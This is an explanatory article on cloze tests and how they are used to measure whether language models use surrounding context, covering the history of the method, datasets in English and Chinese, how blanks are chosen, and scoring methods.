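# Filling blanks in articles as a test of whether language models use the surrounding text, in English and Chinese

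## What a blank-filling test is and what it is supposed to show

A blank-filling test, or cloze test, is an exercise in which someone removes part of a text and a reader has to restore it from what remains. Teachers use it to see how well pupils read, and language examiners use it to rank learners. For about a decade researchers have also given it to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often to find out whether a model makes use of the text in front of it. Here is a short invented passage with one word missing:

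> Marta's bakery delivered its bread by van. In March the council closed the bridge to motor traffic, and the detour added forty minutes to every trip. Marta sold the van and bought a ______. Her customers get their bread on time again, but she complains that the hill on the far bank is hard on her knees.

The missing word is "bicycle". The blank is the place where the word stood, and the context is the text before and after it.

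A tester could set this blank with answer options, say *lorry*, *car*, *motorcycle* and *bicycle*, and have the reader pick one. The wrong options are called distractors. The tester could also have the reader supply a word without any options. "Bicycle" is then right, but "tricycle" fits too, and so, at a stretch, does "handcart", and someone has to decide whether those count. Or the tester could take out the whole sentence about the van and have the reader write the missing passage, a task that researchers call infilling. This allows far more answers, but they still have to fit the rest of the passage. Marta has to cross a bridge that is closed to engines, and she has to use her own legs, or the complaint about her knees makes no sense. "She hired a boy with a handcart" fits the sentence about the detour but not the complaint about her knees at the end.

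Giving the reader options to choose from makes marking trivial but reveals the most about the answer. Asking the reader to write a passage freely reveals nothing, but the response can't be marked against an answer key. Every format is meant to test whether the reader worked out the missing piece from the context, so the blank must be recoverable, meaning that a careful reader could infer its content from the context alone.

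### From readability to exams to machines

Wilson Taylor introduced the cloze procedure in 1953, naming it after closure, the Gestalt psychologists' word for the way people mentally complete an unfinished shape. As Špetla and Foltýnek (2026) recount in *Seventy Years of Cloze Testing*, Taylor's original aim was to measure how readable a text is, and to do it better than the formulas of the day, which relied on features such as sentence length and the number of short words. Taylor deleted every *n*th word of a passage and had a group of people fill the blanks, counting only the original word as correct. The more words the group restored, the more readable the passage was judged to be. In what became the standard version, the passage is about 300 words long, the first and last sentences are often left whole, and every fifth, seventh or twelfth word is deleted.

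Taylor deleted words mechanically because he wanted a sample of everything that makes a text easy or hard. In lines quoted in Andy Matuschak's notes on the 1953 paper, he contrasts this procedure with the ordinary sentence-completion exam, where the examiner picks the words to check particular points of knowledge.

According to *Psycholinguistics*, a survey of the field from the years when Taylor was still developing the method, the two best-known readability formulas both rated a passage by Gertrude Stein very easy. Taylor's readers could hardly restore its missing words. Readers can seldom predict the next word in Stein's writing, and formulas that count words and sentences do not measure that difficulty.

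A cloze score depends on how well the reader's expectations match the writer's choices, so it measures the reader as much as the text. Taylor soon used it to measure readers, reporting in *Recent Developments in the Use of “Cloze Procedure”* (1956) that the scores track differences in comprehension between people, and that the technique also works in Korean and with spoken material. By the 1960s researchers were trying it on learners of English. Native speakers lose few marks when only the original word counts, but it is unfair to deny learners credit for a good synonym. Many examiners therefore began to accept any word that fits, and some offered options to choose from.

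The psychologist John Carroll argued in 1971 that people could fill many blanks from nearby grammatical cues, even in a meaningless text, and that there was no clear evidence that cloze scores measured a grasp of a text's main ideas. Špetla and Foltýnek found at least sixteen studies that tested this objection experimentally, and all but three found that cloze scores do depend on links between sentences. This is a good answer to Carroll about cloze tests in general, but people may still be able to fill a particular blank from nearby cues alone.

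Brown (2002), in *Do Cloze Tests Work?*, reviewed two decades of work on the question and thought that both camps had found evidence for their views, since mechanical deletion removes some words that can be recovered from grammar alone and others that depend on a more distant sentence. Brown had also given the same cloze test to several groups of students. Its reliability, a number between 0 and 1 for how consistently a test ranks the people who take it, was 0.95 in a group of widely mixed ability and 0.31 in a group of similar ability. A blank that everyone or no one fills correctly does not help distinguish between test-takers, whether they are people or models.

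*Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019), a survey, describes how researchers adapted the exam format for machines by removing a word or a name from a passage and having a program put it back. *A Corpus and Evaluation Framework for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (2016) introduced a version in which a whole sentence is missing. The program reads four sentences of a story and chooses between two possible fifth sentences. *Large-scale Cloze Test Dataset Created by Teachers* (2017) used blanks that teachers had chosen for their own pupils.

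### The next word and the word in the middle

A language model is a program that takes the words so far and assigns a probability to each possible next word. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for", "the" 0.33, and "of" almost none. Their Chinese example is 在我的后园，可以看见墙外有两株树，一株是 ("In my backyard, you can see two trees beyond the fence. One is a"), after which the names of trees should be likely and 我们 ("we") unlikely. The line opens Lu Xun's "Autumn Night", in which both trees are date trees. To write text, the program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the process. Models actually work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the difference does not matter here.

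The probabilities come from training on enormous amounts of text. After the model predicts each word, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct word more likely. Jurafsky and Martin compare this to a game that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, played with people around 1950. One player guesses a hidden text one letter at a time, and the other gives the correct letter after each wrong guess.

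A blank in the middle of a text does not suit this procedure, because part of the evidence comes too late. *Psycholinguistics* has a neat case: "Chickens cackle and ___ quack". Almost anyone writes "ducks", and the word that settles it stands after the blank. In Marta's story the sentence about the hill and the knees does the same work. Write *L* for the text before the blank, *R* for the text after it and *x* for a candidate filling. The probability of *x* given both sides is then

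$$P(x \mid L, R) = \frac{P(x \mid L)\; P(R \mid L, x)}{\sum_{x'} P(x' \mid L)\; P(R \mid L, x')}$$

The first factor in the numerator is ordinary next-word prediction. The second is the probability that the rest of the text would follow if *x* stood in the blank. "Car" may score passably on the first, since people who sell a van often buy a car, but it scores badly on the second, because drivers rarely complain about what a hill does to their knees. The denominator is hard to compute because it sums over everything that could stand in the blank, which is the whole vocabulary for one word and too many candidates to list for a missing paragraph. *Back to the Future* (2025), a study of how speakers choose their words, therefore treats this two-sided probability as impractical to compute with a plain next-word model, and its researchers trained a special one.

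One way around the problem is to train the model on blanks. Masked language models, the best known of which is Google's BERT, learn by guessing hidden words from the text on both sides. Jurafsky and Martin call this the cloze task and credit it to Taylor. Such models are good at analysing text, but people do not generally use them to write it.

Most current chatbots process text from left to right, so the tester puts the whole article in the prompt, marks the gap, and asks for the missing piece at the end. The model then has the text on both sides of the blank available when it starts its answer, and the test checks whether it uses that text.

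### What counts as using the context

A model uses the context when the context makes its answer better. A single good answer cannot show this, so testers compare two answers to the same blank, one given with the full text and one given after some or all of the context has been removed or scrambled (context ablation). The improvement from the full text is called the context gain.

"Better" here means a better fit with the article, even if the answer is false in the real world. *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (2024) discusses a test in which a model has to name the capital of Ireland after reading that it is Rome. If the blank were in a story where Ireland is governed from Rome, "Rome" would be the right answer, and a model that wrote "Dublin" would have ignored the text.

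Checking whether the answer changes is not enough either. The same paper points out that added text could lower the probability of a model's top answer from 95% to 51% without changing which answer is most likely. If that answer is correct, the added text has made the prediction worse, but a tester who counts only right answers will not notice.

There are three other ways to arrive at a good answer. One is memory, since a model that saw the article in training may reproduce the missing words without working them out. *OWL* (Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues, 2025) deliberately uses this effect by hiding the name in lines from novels, such as "Of course if ___ was home he'd put it right in a moment", where hardly anyone could write "Tom" without remembering the book.

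A test-taker can also fill a blank by guessing a word that reads fluently with the nearest words, which worried Carroll. In "The old man ___ along the dusty road", another example from *Psycholinguistics*, "limped" or "hobbled" fits whatever the rest of the article is about.

The last is a cue in the answer options that reveals the right choice, such as when it is the "odd one out" that Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) describe in *BenchMarker*. The options for Marta's blank have this fault. Three of the four vehicles have an engine, so a test-taker who has not read any of the story may still choose the bicycle.

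The answer "bicycle" doesn't show whether the model used the closed bridge and the sore knees or only the list of options.

### Scoring the answer

Whatever the format, the tester needs a reference to mark answers against, either the text that originally stood in the blank or another text used in its place. When the model chooses from options or fills in single words, the tester can measure accuracy, the share of blanks that the model fills correctly.

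A test score means little without the chance level, the accuracy that blind guessing would reach. Chance is 25% with four options and 50% in the 2016 test, which offers two story endings, so a score of 70% is respectable on the first and modest on the second. When the model has to supply the word itself, the chance level is slightly above zero, since common words and names will sometimes be right by luck. Srivastava and colleagues estimate it by running the same test on newly published books. A score above chance rules out luck, but the model could still have reached it through memory, guessing from nearby words or cues in the options.

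Counting stops working once the model writes a sentence or a paragraph, because many different texts could fill the blank well. A program can still count the words that the answer shares with the reference, which takes little computation, but Jurafsky and Martin note that an excellent translation could share no words with the human version. Two good answers for Marta's missing sentence could also share very few words, such as "She bought a bicycle and got rid of the van" and "A second-hand tricycle replaced the old Ford".

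For this reason testers often use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answer against written criteria. The judge may score one answer at a time or choose the better of two, and Jurafsky and Martin recommend comparing its verdicts with those of human experts on a small sample. The criteria matter as much as the judge. The sentence about the boy with the handcart may well pass if the criteria require only a fluent sentence that suits the story, but it fails if they require one that accounts for the bread arriving on time and for Marta's knees.

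## Choosing the article and the blank

A test of context use needs an article whose parts depend on one another. Marta's story qualifies, because the bicycle makes sense only if the reader knows that the council has closed the bridge. An encyclopedia entry is often more like a list of facts whose order hardly matters, so a reader who skips the third sentence can still follow the fourth.

It is hard to tell which articles will work without trying them out. In the 1990s Brown built fifty cloze tests from passages of 350 to 500 words, drawn at random from books in a public library. Trace (2023) reports in *The Influence of Passage Cohesion on Cloze Test Item Difficulty* that only 23 of them had enough working blanks, a reliability of at least 0.80 and a reasonable spread of scores. It is a good idea to try out about twice as many articles as the test needs.

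### Deleting by rule

Taylor's rule is to delete every *n*th word, so the tester doesn't choose the blanks. If we fill in Marta's story and then delete every seventh word, the blanks fall on *van*, *bridge*, *added*, *sold*, *her*, *again*, *on* and *her*. A reader needs other sentences to fill the first two. Marta later sells the van, and without the "far bank" at the end, *road* would fit as well as *bridge*. A reader can fill the other six from the sentences they appear in, though *now* would fit as well as *again*. If the count starts one word earlier, the blanks are *by*, *the*, *detour*, *Marta*, *bicycle*, *time*, *hill* and *on*. The starting point therefore determines whether the test includes the most interesting blank in the story.

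Small words like *the* and *on* are the most common in English, so mechanical deletion removes many of them. McKamey (2006) reports in *Getting Closure on Cloze* that the language testers Alderson and Bachman objected that readers can restore such words from grammar alone. Both wanted testers to choose the blanks deliberately and target words that tie one sentence to another.

A compromise is to delete only words of a certain class. The *Children's Book Test*, an English dataset, gives the reader twenty sentences of a story and removes one word from the twenty-first: a name, a common noun, a verb or a preposition. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Dataset for the First Evaluation on Chinese Machine Reading Comprehension*, note that changing the story had little effect on the answers for verbs and prepositions, so later researchers concentrated on names and nouns. Their own test removes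 names and nouns from Chinese children's stories, and the missing word must also occur elsewhere in the passage. This requirement reveals some information about the answer, since a program that always chose the most frequent word in the passage scored 14%, while one that picked a word at random scored under 2%.

### Whether a blank reaches beyond its sentence

Carroll argued that people could fill cloze blanks from nearby grammar. Shuffling the sentences of a passage tests this claim, because it keeps each sentence intact but breaks the connections between them. If scores drop, readers must have been using those connections.

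In *The Cloze Procedure*, a master's thesis, Chihara (1976) made a natural and a shuffled version of each of two prose passages, one with 56 blanks and the other with 48. The results appeared in a 1977 journal article with three co-authors. Forty-one native speakers of English and 201 Japanese adults learning English each did one passage in natural order and the other in shuffled order, so each person could be compared with themselves. Both groups found the shuffled passages harder, and the difference grew with the reader's command of English. This makes sense if good readers follow the argument from sentence to sentence while weaker readers rely on the words next to the blank.

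The shuffled tests also seemed to measure a different skill. Chihara correlated the scores with those on other English tests, where a correlation of 1 means perfect agreement. Scores on the natural passages correlated best with a listening test (0.65), while scores on the shuffled ones correlated best with tests of grammar (0.80) and vocabulary (0.72).

In 1982 Shanahan, Kamil and Tobin reported the opposite. Their native speakers did about equally well whether or not the sentences were shuffled. Markham (1988), in *The Cloze Procedure and Intersentential Comprehension in College-Level German*, notes that they first lengthened or shortened each sentence until its word count was a multiple of five. Henk responded, also in 1982, that this editing probably damaged the links between sentences, so that even the unshuffled text was unnatural. Jonz later offered another explanation, that shuffling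 does little harm to texts whose sentences are in list order, including the encyclopedic kind that Shanahan and his colleagues used.

Markham's own experiment is more worrying for defenders of the cloze test because it met some of these objections. He left the sentences as they were, deleted every eighth word of two German texts, and gave them to 124 college students with the sentences in either natural or shuffled order. The average scores were 34.0 for natural order and 31.0 for shuffled when only the original word counted, and 62.5 and 59.7 when any acceptable word counted. Neither difference was statistically significant. He also moved five sentences from each text into the other, where the surrounding text was no help, and students filled the blanks in those sentences about as well as they did in the original place.

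Still, the shuffled group scored slightly lower by both counts, and a different group of about forty people took each version. A real loss of a few points could easily go unnoticed in a comparison that small. Markham's results rule out a large effect of sentence order on scores for his two texts, but some blanks may still have depended on other sentences.

The 1977 team returned to the question in 1985, with Chávez-Oller now first author. Brown lists this paper, like the first, among the work claiming that cloze items mainly test understanding across sentences. He lists Alderson, Porter and Markham on the other side. By then the two sides were largely arguing about averages over whole tests, and those averages depend on which words happened to be deleted.

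McKamey describes two small studies that chose blanks differently and found that readers relied on different parts of the text. Sasaki (1996) had eight learners of English think aloud while they filled in a text with every sixth word missing. For most blanks, they relied on information within the clause. Yamashita (2003) also had twelve readers think aloud, but the tester had chosen blanks that required information from other sentences. These readers referred most often to information elsewhere in the text.

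The best evidence on how much context a blank needs comes from Trace's *Clozing the gap* (2020), which sorted blanks one at a time. It used fifteen of Brown's tests, each with every twelfth word missing. The tests had 449 blanks in all, and 675 native speakers and 2,246 learners of English had already filled them in. Trace then recruited native speakers online and varied how much of the surrounding text they saw, to find the least context that let people restore each word. The sentence containing the blank was enough for 100 of the blanks, and 72 needed text from outside it. Trace could not sort the other 277, either because several words fitted or because the answer depended on something outside the passage.

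The count supports Brown's view that each camp was right about some blanks. But only 16% of the blanks in this set test whether a reader follows the text from sentence to sentence, and the majority were blanks that people could not reliably restore to the original word. In Trace's later analysis, 19 of the 449 blanks had no correct answers from the learners. The blanks that needed other sentences were not significantly harder than the rest, so a tester cannot find them by keeping the difficult ones.

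Markham points out that picking blanks by hand gives up Taylor's representative sample of everything that makes a text easy or hard. *Cloze testing for comprehension assessment* (2019) introduced *HyTeC-cloze*, a procedure that combines mechanical and deliberate deletion and accepts answers with the right meaning. In a trial with 2,926 Dutch secondary-school pupils and 120 different tests, it was as reliable and valid as standardised reading tests, and sometimes more so.

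### Counting what people write

Sorting blanks in this way requires a measure of how predictable a missing word is. The usual one is cloze probability, the share of people who write a given word in the blank. Suppose that forty people fill Marta's blank with the whole story in front of them, and forty others see only "Marta sold the van and bought a ___". The counts might come out like this:

| Answer | Whole story | That sentence only |
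|---|---|---|
| bicycle | 28 | 3 |
| car | 2 | 19 |
| tricycle | 4 | 0 |
| handcart | 3 | 0 |
| lorry | 0 | 6 |
| motorcycle | 0 | 5 |
| anything else | 3 | 7 |

The cloze probability of "bicycle" is 28/40 = 0.70 given the whole story and 3/40 = 0.075 given only its own sentence. Most of the word's predictability therefore comes from outside that sentence, which makes it a good blank for testing context use.

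*Clozing the Gap* (Nair and Oh, 2026) describes an experiment like this. It used 216 sets of three sentences, with the same word missing from all three, and about ninety people filled each blank. In one set the missing word is "glasses". The first sentence is "Her vision is terrible and she has to wear ___ in class", and the other two begin "She looks very different when" and "Her mother was adamant that". On average across the sets, 91% of people wrote the missing word in the first kind of sentence, 20% in the second and 1% in the third.

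The share for any single blank is a rough estimate. With forty readers, the smallest share above zero is 0.025, and a word that one person in five hundred would write will usually not appear. The 0.70 is also uncertain, since another forty readers could easily produce 0.60 or 0.80. Asking more people costs money, and Nair and Oh note that most studies collect fewer than a hundred answers per blank.

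A language model can give a probability to every word with little computation, so it could be used in place of human readers. Jacobs and Grobol (2026) tested how well this works in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*. They took 3,085 English sentence beginnings, nearly all seven to ten words long, and at least a hundred people had supplied the next word for each one. They compared these answers with the probabilities from Pythia, a family of models that were trained on the same text and differ mainly in size. The smallest has 14 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and the largest they used has 2.8 billion.

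Larger models ranked the possible words more like people do. After "He hated bees and feared encountering a", people most often wrote *hive*, *swarm*, *bee*, *nest* and *wasp*. The five most likely continuations from a model with 160 million parameters included *new*, a word that is common after "a" but has nothing to do with bees. The largest model's top five included *colony*. Jacobs and Grobol also found that smaller models followed the statistics of short word sequences more closely, and concluded that larger ones are better at predicting words whose meaning fits.

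But even the largest Pythia model gave human answers too little probability. Words that three in four people had written got an average probability of about 0.25. Keeping only the blanks that such a model fills confidently would therefore discard many that most readers find easy. Pythia models are much smaller than those that run current chatbots, so the size of this gap may be different for newer models. The sentence beginnings were also too short to test predictions that depend on a long article.

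### Blanks that teachers choose

Teachers have long picked blanks by hand for exams. *Large-scale Cloze Test Dataset Created by Teachers* introduced *CLOTH*, a dataset of such exams. The texts are in English, and teachers in China wrote the exams to prepare pupils for high-school and college entrance exams. The researchers gathered them from three public websites, found that half the passages were duplicates, and ended up with 7,131 passages and 99,433 blanks. Each blank has four options, which all fit the sentence grammatically unless the blank tests grammar.

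One passage is about Nancy, who arrives early for her first day as a secretary and finds nobody in the office. She thinks, "I am the ___ to arrive," and the options are *last*, *second*, *third* and *first*. All four fit the sentence, and the reader can only tell that *first* is right from the sentence before, where the office is empty. Earlier in the passage, Nancy "___ the door open", and the options are *turned*, *pushed*, *knocked* and *forced*. To fill that blank, the reader mostly needs to know which verb English uses with a door.

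To see how common each sort is, the researchers had online workers label 3,000 of the blanks:

| What the blank needs | Share |
|---|---|
| Grammar, such as tense or a preposition | 26.5% |
| A content word that the same sentence settles | 50.3% |
| A word to copy or paraphrase from elsewhere in the text | 4.4% |
| Reasoning over several sentences | 18.0% |
| Other | 0.7% |

The two rows of blanks that call for information from beyond the sentence add up to only 22.4% of the total. That is reasonable in an exam, since teachers have good reason to test vocabulary and grammar. But most of the blanks in *CLOTH* test something other than context use, so a tester who wants to measure context use would do better to keep only the blanks in those two rows.

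The model scores in the study support the same conclusion. A language model that saw only the sentence with the blank chose correctly 69.5% of the time. With three sentences it reached 70.7%, while people with the whole passage reached 85.9%. People lost their advantage over the model when the researchers showed them only one sentence. Current models score far higher than these 2017 programs, but the mix of blanks has not changed, so a high score on *CLOTH* can still come largely from blanks that can be filled from one sentence.

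### Blanks that readers have screened

*LAMBADA*, a dataset of English novel passages, contains only blanks that passed the comparison in the table about Marta. In *The LAMBADA dataset*, Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016) wanted words that people can guess from a whole passage but not from its last sentence. This needs checking because, in the earlier *Children's Book Test*, people could often guess a word from the last sentence alone if they could guess it from the full passage. They could not guess about a fifth of the words at all.

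The blank in *LAMBADA* is always the last word of the passage, and the passages average about 75 words. In one, a woman tells a man that she had feared losing the baby, and that the baby was not planned. He answers, "Do you honestly think that I would want you to have a ___?" Many words could complete that sentence on its own, but the earlier conversation makes it clear that the missing word is "miscarriage".

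Paperno and colleagues took their text from unpublished novels, so that general knowledge would be of little help. They first used four small language models to remove passages whose last word was too easy, meaning that any of the models gave it a probability of 0.00175 or more. People then screened a random sample of the rest in three steps:

1. One person reads the whole passage and guesses the last word. If the guess is wrong, the passage is out. This removed 84–86% of the passages.
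2. A second person does the same. This removed another 6–7% of the original number.
3. Up to ten other people see only the last sentence and get three guesses each. If anyone finds the word, the passage is out. This removed a further 3–5%.

About one passage in 25 passed all the steps, giving a dataset of 10,022 passages at an average cost of $1.24 each. The second step exists because, in a pilot study, the first let through words that one unusually able or lucky reader had guessed. A word that only half of all readers would guess still passes both steps one time in four, and more than 200,000 passages entered the first step, so a fair number of such words will have got through.

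The screening also changed the kind of word being tested. Names make up 48% of the remaining words, and the missing word already appears in the context in more than 80% of the passages, compared with under 15% before screening. Most verbs and adjectives dropped out because people either guessed them from the last sentence alone or could not guess them. *LAMBADA* is therefore largely a test of keeping track of who is speaking to whom and what they have been talking about. Paperno and colleagues suggest that people find this easier than predicting what happens next in a story.

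None of the models that *LAMBADA*'s builders tried in 2016 got more than 1% of the words right. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 got about 86% right after a few worked examples. A year later, the builders of a Chinese successor called the original outdated and added that its source texts might be in the training data of newer models. Using unpublished novels was a sensible precaution in 2016, but it doesn't protect the test once a model has trained on them.

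Testers can also let a language model alone choose the blank, as C3EBench does for whole passages and MGAL does for sentences.

### Characters and words in Chinese

Chinese has no spaces between words, so a tester who wants to delete a word must first decide where it begins and ends. Deleting a single character avoids this decision, but most Chinese words have two or more characters, so the remaining ones give away part of the answer.

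The Chinese word for bicycle is 自行车, literally "self-moving vehicle". If Marta's blank removes only the last character, hardly any reader needs the story to complete 自行_ with 车. If it removes the first two, the reader can tell from _ _车 that the answer is a vehicle and rule out a horse without using the story. Readers have to rely on the context alone only if the blank removes all three characters.

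Removing whole words requires a segmenter, a program that splits Chinese text into words, and segmenters sometimes split the same text differently. 自行车道 (bicycle lane) could be one word, or 自行车 (bicycle) followed by 道 (lane). With the second split, a tester could blank out 道 alone and leave "bicycle ___", which is nearly as easy to fill as the half-word above.

*Chinese WPLC* (Ge, Sun and colleagues, 2021) is the Chinese successor to *LAMBADA*, with 9,301 passages from a collection of about 69,000 novels. Ge, Sun and colleagues ran three word segmenters on each passage and kept it only if all three agreed on the last word. The missing word can have up to four characters, so it can be one of the four-character idioms common in Chinese prose. If the last word was very common, such as a particle, they used the word before it, and if that was also very common, they dropped the passage.

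They then discarded every passage whose missing word one of their two filter models placed among its five best guesses, whether the model saw the whole passage or only the last sentence. Among the rest they preferred passages for which this ratio was greater than *e*, about 2.72:

$$\text{Ratio}(w) = \frac{P(w \mid \text{earlier text and last sentence})}{P(w \mid \text{last sentence})}$$

Here *w* is the missing word and each *P* is a model's probability for it. With the invented counts for Marta, the ratio for "bicycle" would be 0.70/0.075, or about 9. A ratio of 1 means the earlier text doesn't make the word more likely. People then screened the passages in three steps much like those of *LAMBADA*, except that three people tried to guess the word from the last sentence alone.

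The Chinese dataset has a different mix of missing words from the English dataset it was modelled on. Common nouns account for 60.5% of them, verbs for 19.9% and names for only 6.7%. The requirement that three segmenters agree may partly explain the shortage of names, which are often hard to split. Of 100 sampled passages, 64 contained the missing word earlier in the text, and another 15 contained a word of similar meaning.

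Readers who had not taken part in the screening guessed 57.3% of the words on the first try, which shows how often lucky guesses can get words through a screening by two people. The best model in 2021, the 13-billion-parameter version of PanGu-α, got 12.1%. The gap reflects more than reading ability. The passages had been filtered with two language models to remove words that such models predict easily, and those two models score zero by construction. The readers also knew how many characters the missing word had, which, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge, the models could not use in the same way. For Marta's blank, a length of three would rule out 汽车 (car) and 卡车 (lorry) and leave 三轮车 (tricycle) and 摩托车 (motorcycle) as possible answers. A comparison of people with models, or of Chinese with English, is fair only if both sides get the same hint or none.

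### A rule for recoverable content

A tester without a crowd of paid readers can apply the logic of these screenings by underlining the words in the article that determine the answer. If there are none, the missing content is not recoverable. If they are all in the same sentence as the blank, the content is recoverable, but the blank tests only whether the model uses that sentence.

Ten people who have not seen the article can then check the underlining. Five of them read the whole text, and the blank passes if at least four supply the right content. The other five read only the sentence with the blank, and the blank is dropped if more than one of them succeeds. A blank that nine in ten readers of the whole text can fill passes the first check 92% of the time, and one that half of them can fill passes it 19% of the time. When the missing piece is a sentence or a paragraph, the rule applies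 to each point it makes, since readers may agree on the points but will hardly ever agree on the wording.

Here is an invented news item with two blanks:

> The ferry broke down in June, and the company sent a spare boat that could carry twelve passengers. On the first morning, sixty passengers were waiting on the quay. The captain left with a full boat every time and needed ______ trips to clear the quay. He told a reporter that he had last been this busy in ______.

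The first blank replaced "five". The words to underline are "twelve people" and "sixty passengers", which are outside the sentence with the blank, and "a full boat", which is inside it. A reader with the whole item can divide sixty by twelve, while a reader with only that sentence knows that a number is missing but has to guess which. The blank passes, and a wrong answer means that the reader missed one of the figures or made an arithmetic mistake.

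The answer to the second blank is "1998", but nothing in the surrounding text points to it. Readers will write "August", "2019" or "years", all of which fit. Accepting any of them would turn the blank into a test of grammar, and accepting only "1998" would mark careful readers wrong for not knowing something missing from the text. If the item were real and a model wrote "1998", the most likely explanation would be that the story was in its training data.

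## Tests with answer options, in English and Chinese

*Mask and Cloze* (2022), a paper on writing cloze questions automatically, notes that people tend to answer multiple-choice questions by elimination, which takes limited command of the language. How much a list of options gives away depends on how the tester builds the list and gets the model to choose from it.

### A list for each blank or one pool for all

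*CLOTH* gives every blank its own four options. Other tests remove several sentences from a passage, mix them with a few spare ones, and have the reader put each removed sentence back, so all the blanks share one pool of candidates. When a passage has several blanks, testers usually report both accuracy per blank and passage accuracy, the share of passages in which every blank is right.

Suppose a passage has five blanks, each with its own four options. Someone who guesses blindly has a 25% chance of getting any one blank right and a (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024, chance of getting all five right. If the five blanks instead share a pool of seven candidates, and each candidate can be used only once, a blind guess at any one blank is right 1 time in 7, or about 14%. There are 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 2,520 ways to fill the passage and only one is correct, so the chance of getting all five right is 1 in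 2,520, or about 0.04%.

A shared pool makes it harder to guess every blank correctly, but it helps readers who know some of the answers. With separate lists, a reader who is sure of three blanks and guesses the other two gets both guesses right 1 time in 16. With the pool of seven, four candidates are left, and there are 4 × 3 = 12 ways to place them, so the chance is 1 in 12. If the pool had no spare sentences, only two candidates would be left, and the reader would get both blanks right half the time. A shared pool therefore needs a few distractors.

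Mistakes also tend to come in pairs, because a reader who puts a sentence in the wrong blank can no longer use it in the right one.

### Asking for a letter or comparing probabilities

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a standard for running multiple-choice tests on language models, describes two ways to get an answer from a model. Its example is a school science question about what the Earth's core is mostly made of, with the options basalt, iron, magma and quartz. In letter scoring, the model gets the question and all four options, labelled A to D, and chooses a letter. In probability scoring, the model gets only the question. The tester adds each option after the question in turn, and the option the model gives the highest probability counts as its answer.

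Evaluation suites such as *OLMES* call probability scoring the "cloze formulation". The name is confusing because it refers only to the scoring, and the question need not contain a blank. For example, a tester can use the cloze formulation to score a general-knowledge quiz, and can score a cloze test by letter instead.

Probability scoring gives the model one option at a time, so the model cannot compare the options. For example, it cannot use the fact that three of the four vehicles offered for Marta's blank have an engine. For the same reason, the method fails when one of the options is "none of the above".

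Long options are also at a disadvantage, because each extra word multiplies the probability by another number below one. Suppose one option has two tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, and another has six tokens, each with a probability of 0.3. The first has a total probability of 0.01 and the second about 0.0007, although the model found every word of the second more likely. A common correction divides the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens:

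$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{\ln P(a \mid q)}{n_a}$$

Here *q* is the question, *a* is the option and *nₐ* is its length in tokens. The short option now scores −2.3 and the long one −1.2, so the long one wins. Another correction divides the option's probability by its probability without the question. This helps an unusual phrase such as "whirlpool bath", which would otherwise score below "bathtub" even where it is the right answer. The ratio that Ge and colleagues used to pick their Chinese blanks uses the same idea.

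For a blank in the middle of a text, the tester can score the words after it instead. *OLMES* uses this method for *WinoGrande*, a set of short English texts, each with a blank and two possible fillings. A similar item would be "The crate did not fit in Marta's van because the ___ was too big", with the options *crate* and *van*. The tester puts each option in the blank and compares the probabilities of "was too big". The scored words are the same both times, so length does not affect the comparison. This comparison uses the second factor in the formula for a two-sided blank, the probability that the rest of the text would follow.

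The two methods can give very different scores for the same model. Gu and colleagues tested fifteen models on *ARC-Challenge*, a set of school science questions. The eight weakest did about as well as chance when they had to pick a letter, but better than chance under probability scoring. The strongest, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, scored 93.7% by letter and 69.0% by probability. Models seem to learn the letter format during training. OLMo-7B could not use it until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens.

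The kind of question matters as well. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, ran 22 models on eight tests with both methods, without showing them any worked examples. These are the average scores on four of the tests:

| Test | What the model has to do | Chance | By letter | By probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MMLU* | Answer exam questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 63.6% | 40.1% |
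| *CommonsenseQA* | Answer questions about everyday things | 20% | 69.4% | 39.7% |
| *HellaSwag* | Choose how a passage continues | 25% | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| *WinoGrande* | Fill a blank with one of two words | 50% | 58.1% | 65.6% |

Letter scoring was better for questions, and probability scoring was better for continuing a text, which is what models spend most of their training doing. Showing the models up to ten worked examples narrowed the gap but often did not close it. On *HellaSwag*, the average model scored barely above chance by letter but did quite well by probability. That average includes small models, though, and Gu and colleagues found that the strongest models did about as well by letter as by probability on *HellaSwag* and *WinoGrande*.

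The *OLMES* rule is to run both methods and report the better score, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a later family of OLMo models, follows it. That is reasonable for ranking models of different strength, but a tester measuring context gain should use the same method with and without the context. Otherwise, switching from letters to probabilities could produce a 20-point gain unrelated to the article. Letter scores can also change when the options swap places, an effect the MGAL team tested.

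### Choosing the ending without the story

No scoring method helps if the options themselves reveal the answer. The best-known case is the 2016 *Story Cloze Test*, which offers two possible endings for each story. Online workers wrote five-sentence stories for it. Other workers read the first four sentences of some of these stories, and each wrote a right ending and a wrong one. Both endings had to involve a character from the story and sound sensible on their own.

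The design looked careful. The same person wrote both endings for each item, so a program could not exploit differences between writers. The builders also tried nine simple programs, and none scored much above the 50% expected from guessing. People answered every item correctly.

Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, then built a program that was given the endings without the stories. It learned to tell right endings from wrong ones by their length and by short sequences of words and letters, using about 3,400 labelled endings. It chose the right ending 72.4% of the time, less than three points below the best published system at the time. Cai and colleagues independently reached 72.5% using only the endings.

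The cues came from the writing task, because people write wrong endings differently from right ones. Wrong endings were slightly shorter, used fewer pronouns and had more negative words such as "hates". In one story, Ramona is unhappy at work, is refused a raise and arranges an interview elsewhere. The right ending is "She was offered the new job at a higher salary", and the wrong one is "Ramona had no reason to want to change jobs anymore". The wrong ending repeats her name where the right one uses a pronoun, and it contains a negation. *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test* (Sharma, Allen and colleagues, 2018) found both patterns across the dataset. It also found that "pizza" was common in wrong endings, perhaps because it is the first wrong object that comes to a writer's mind.

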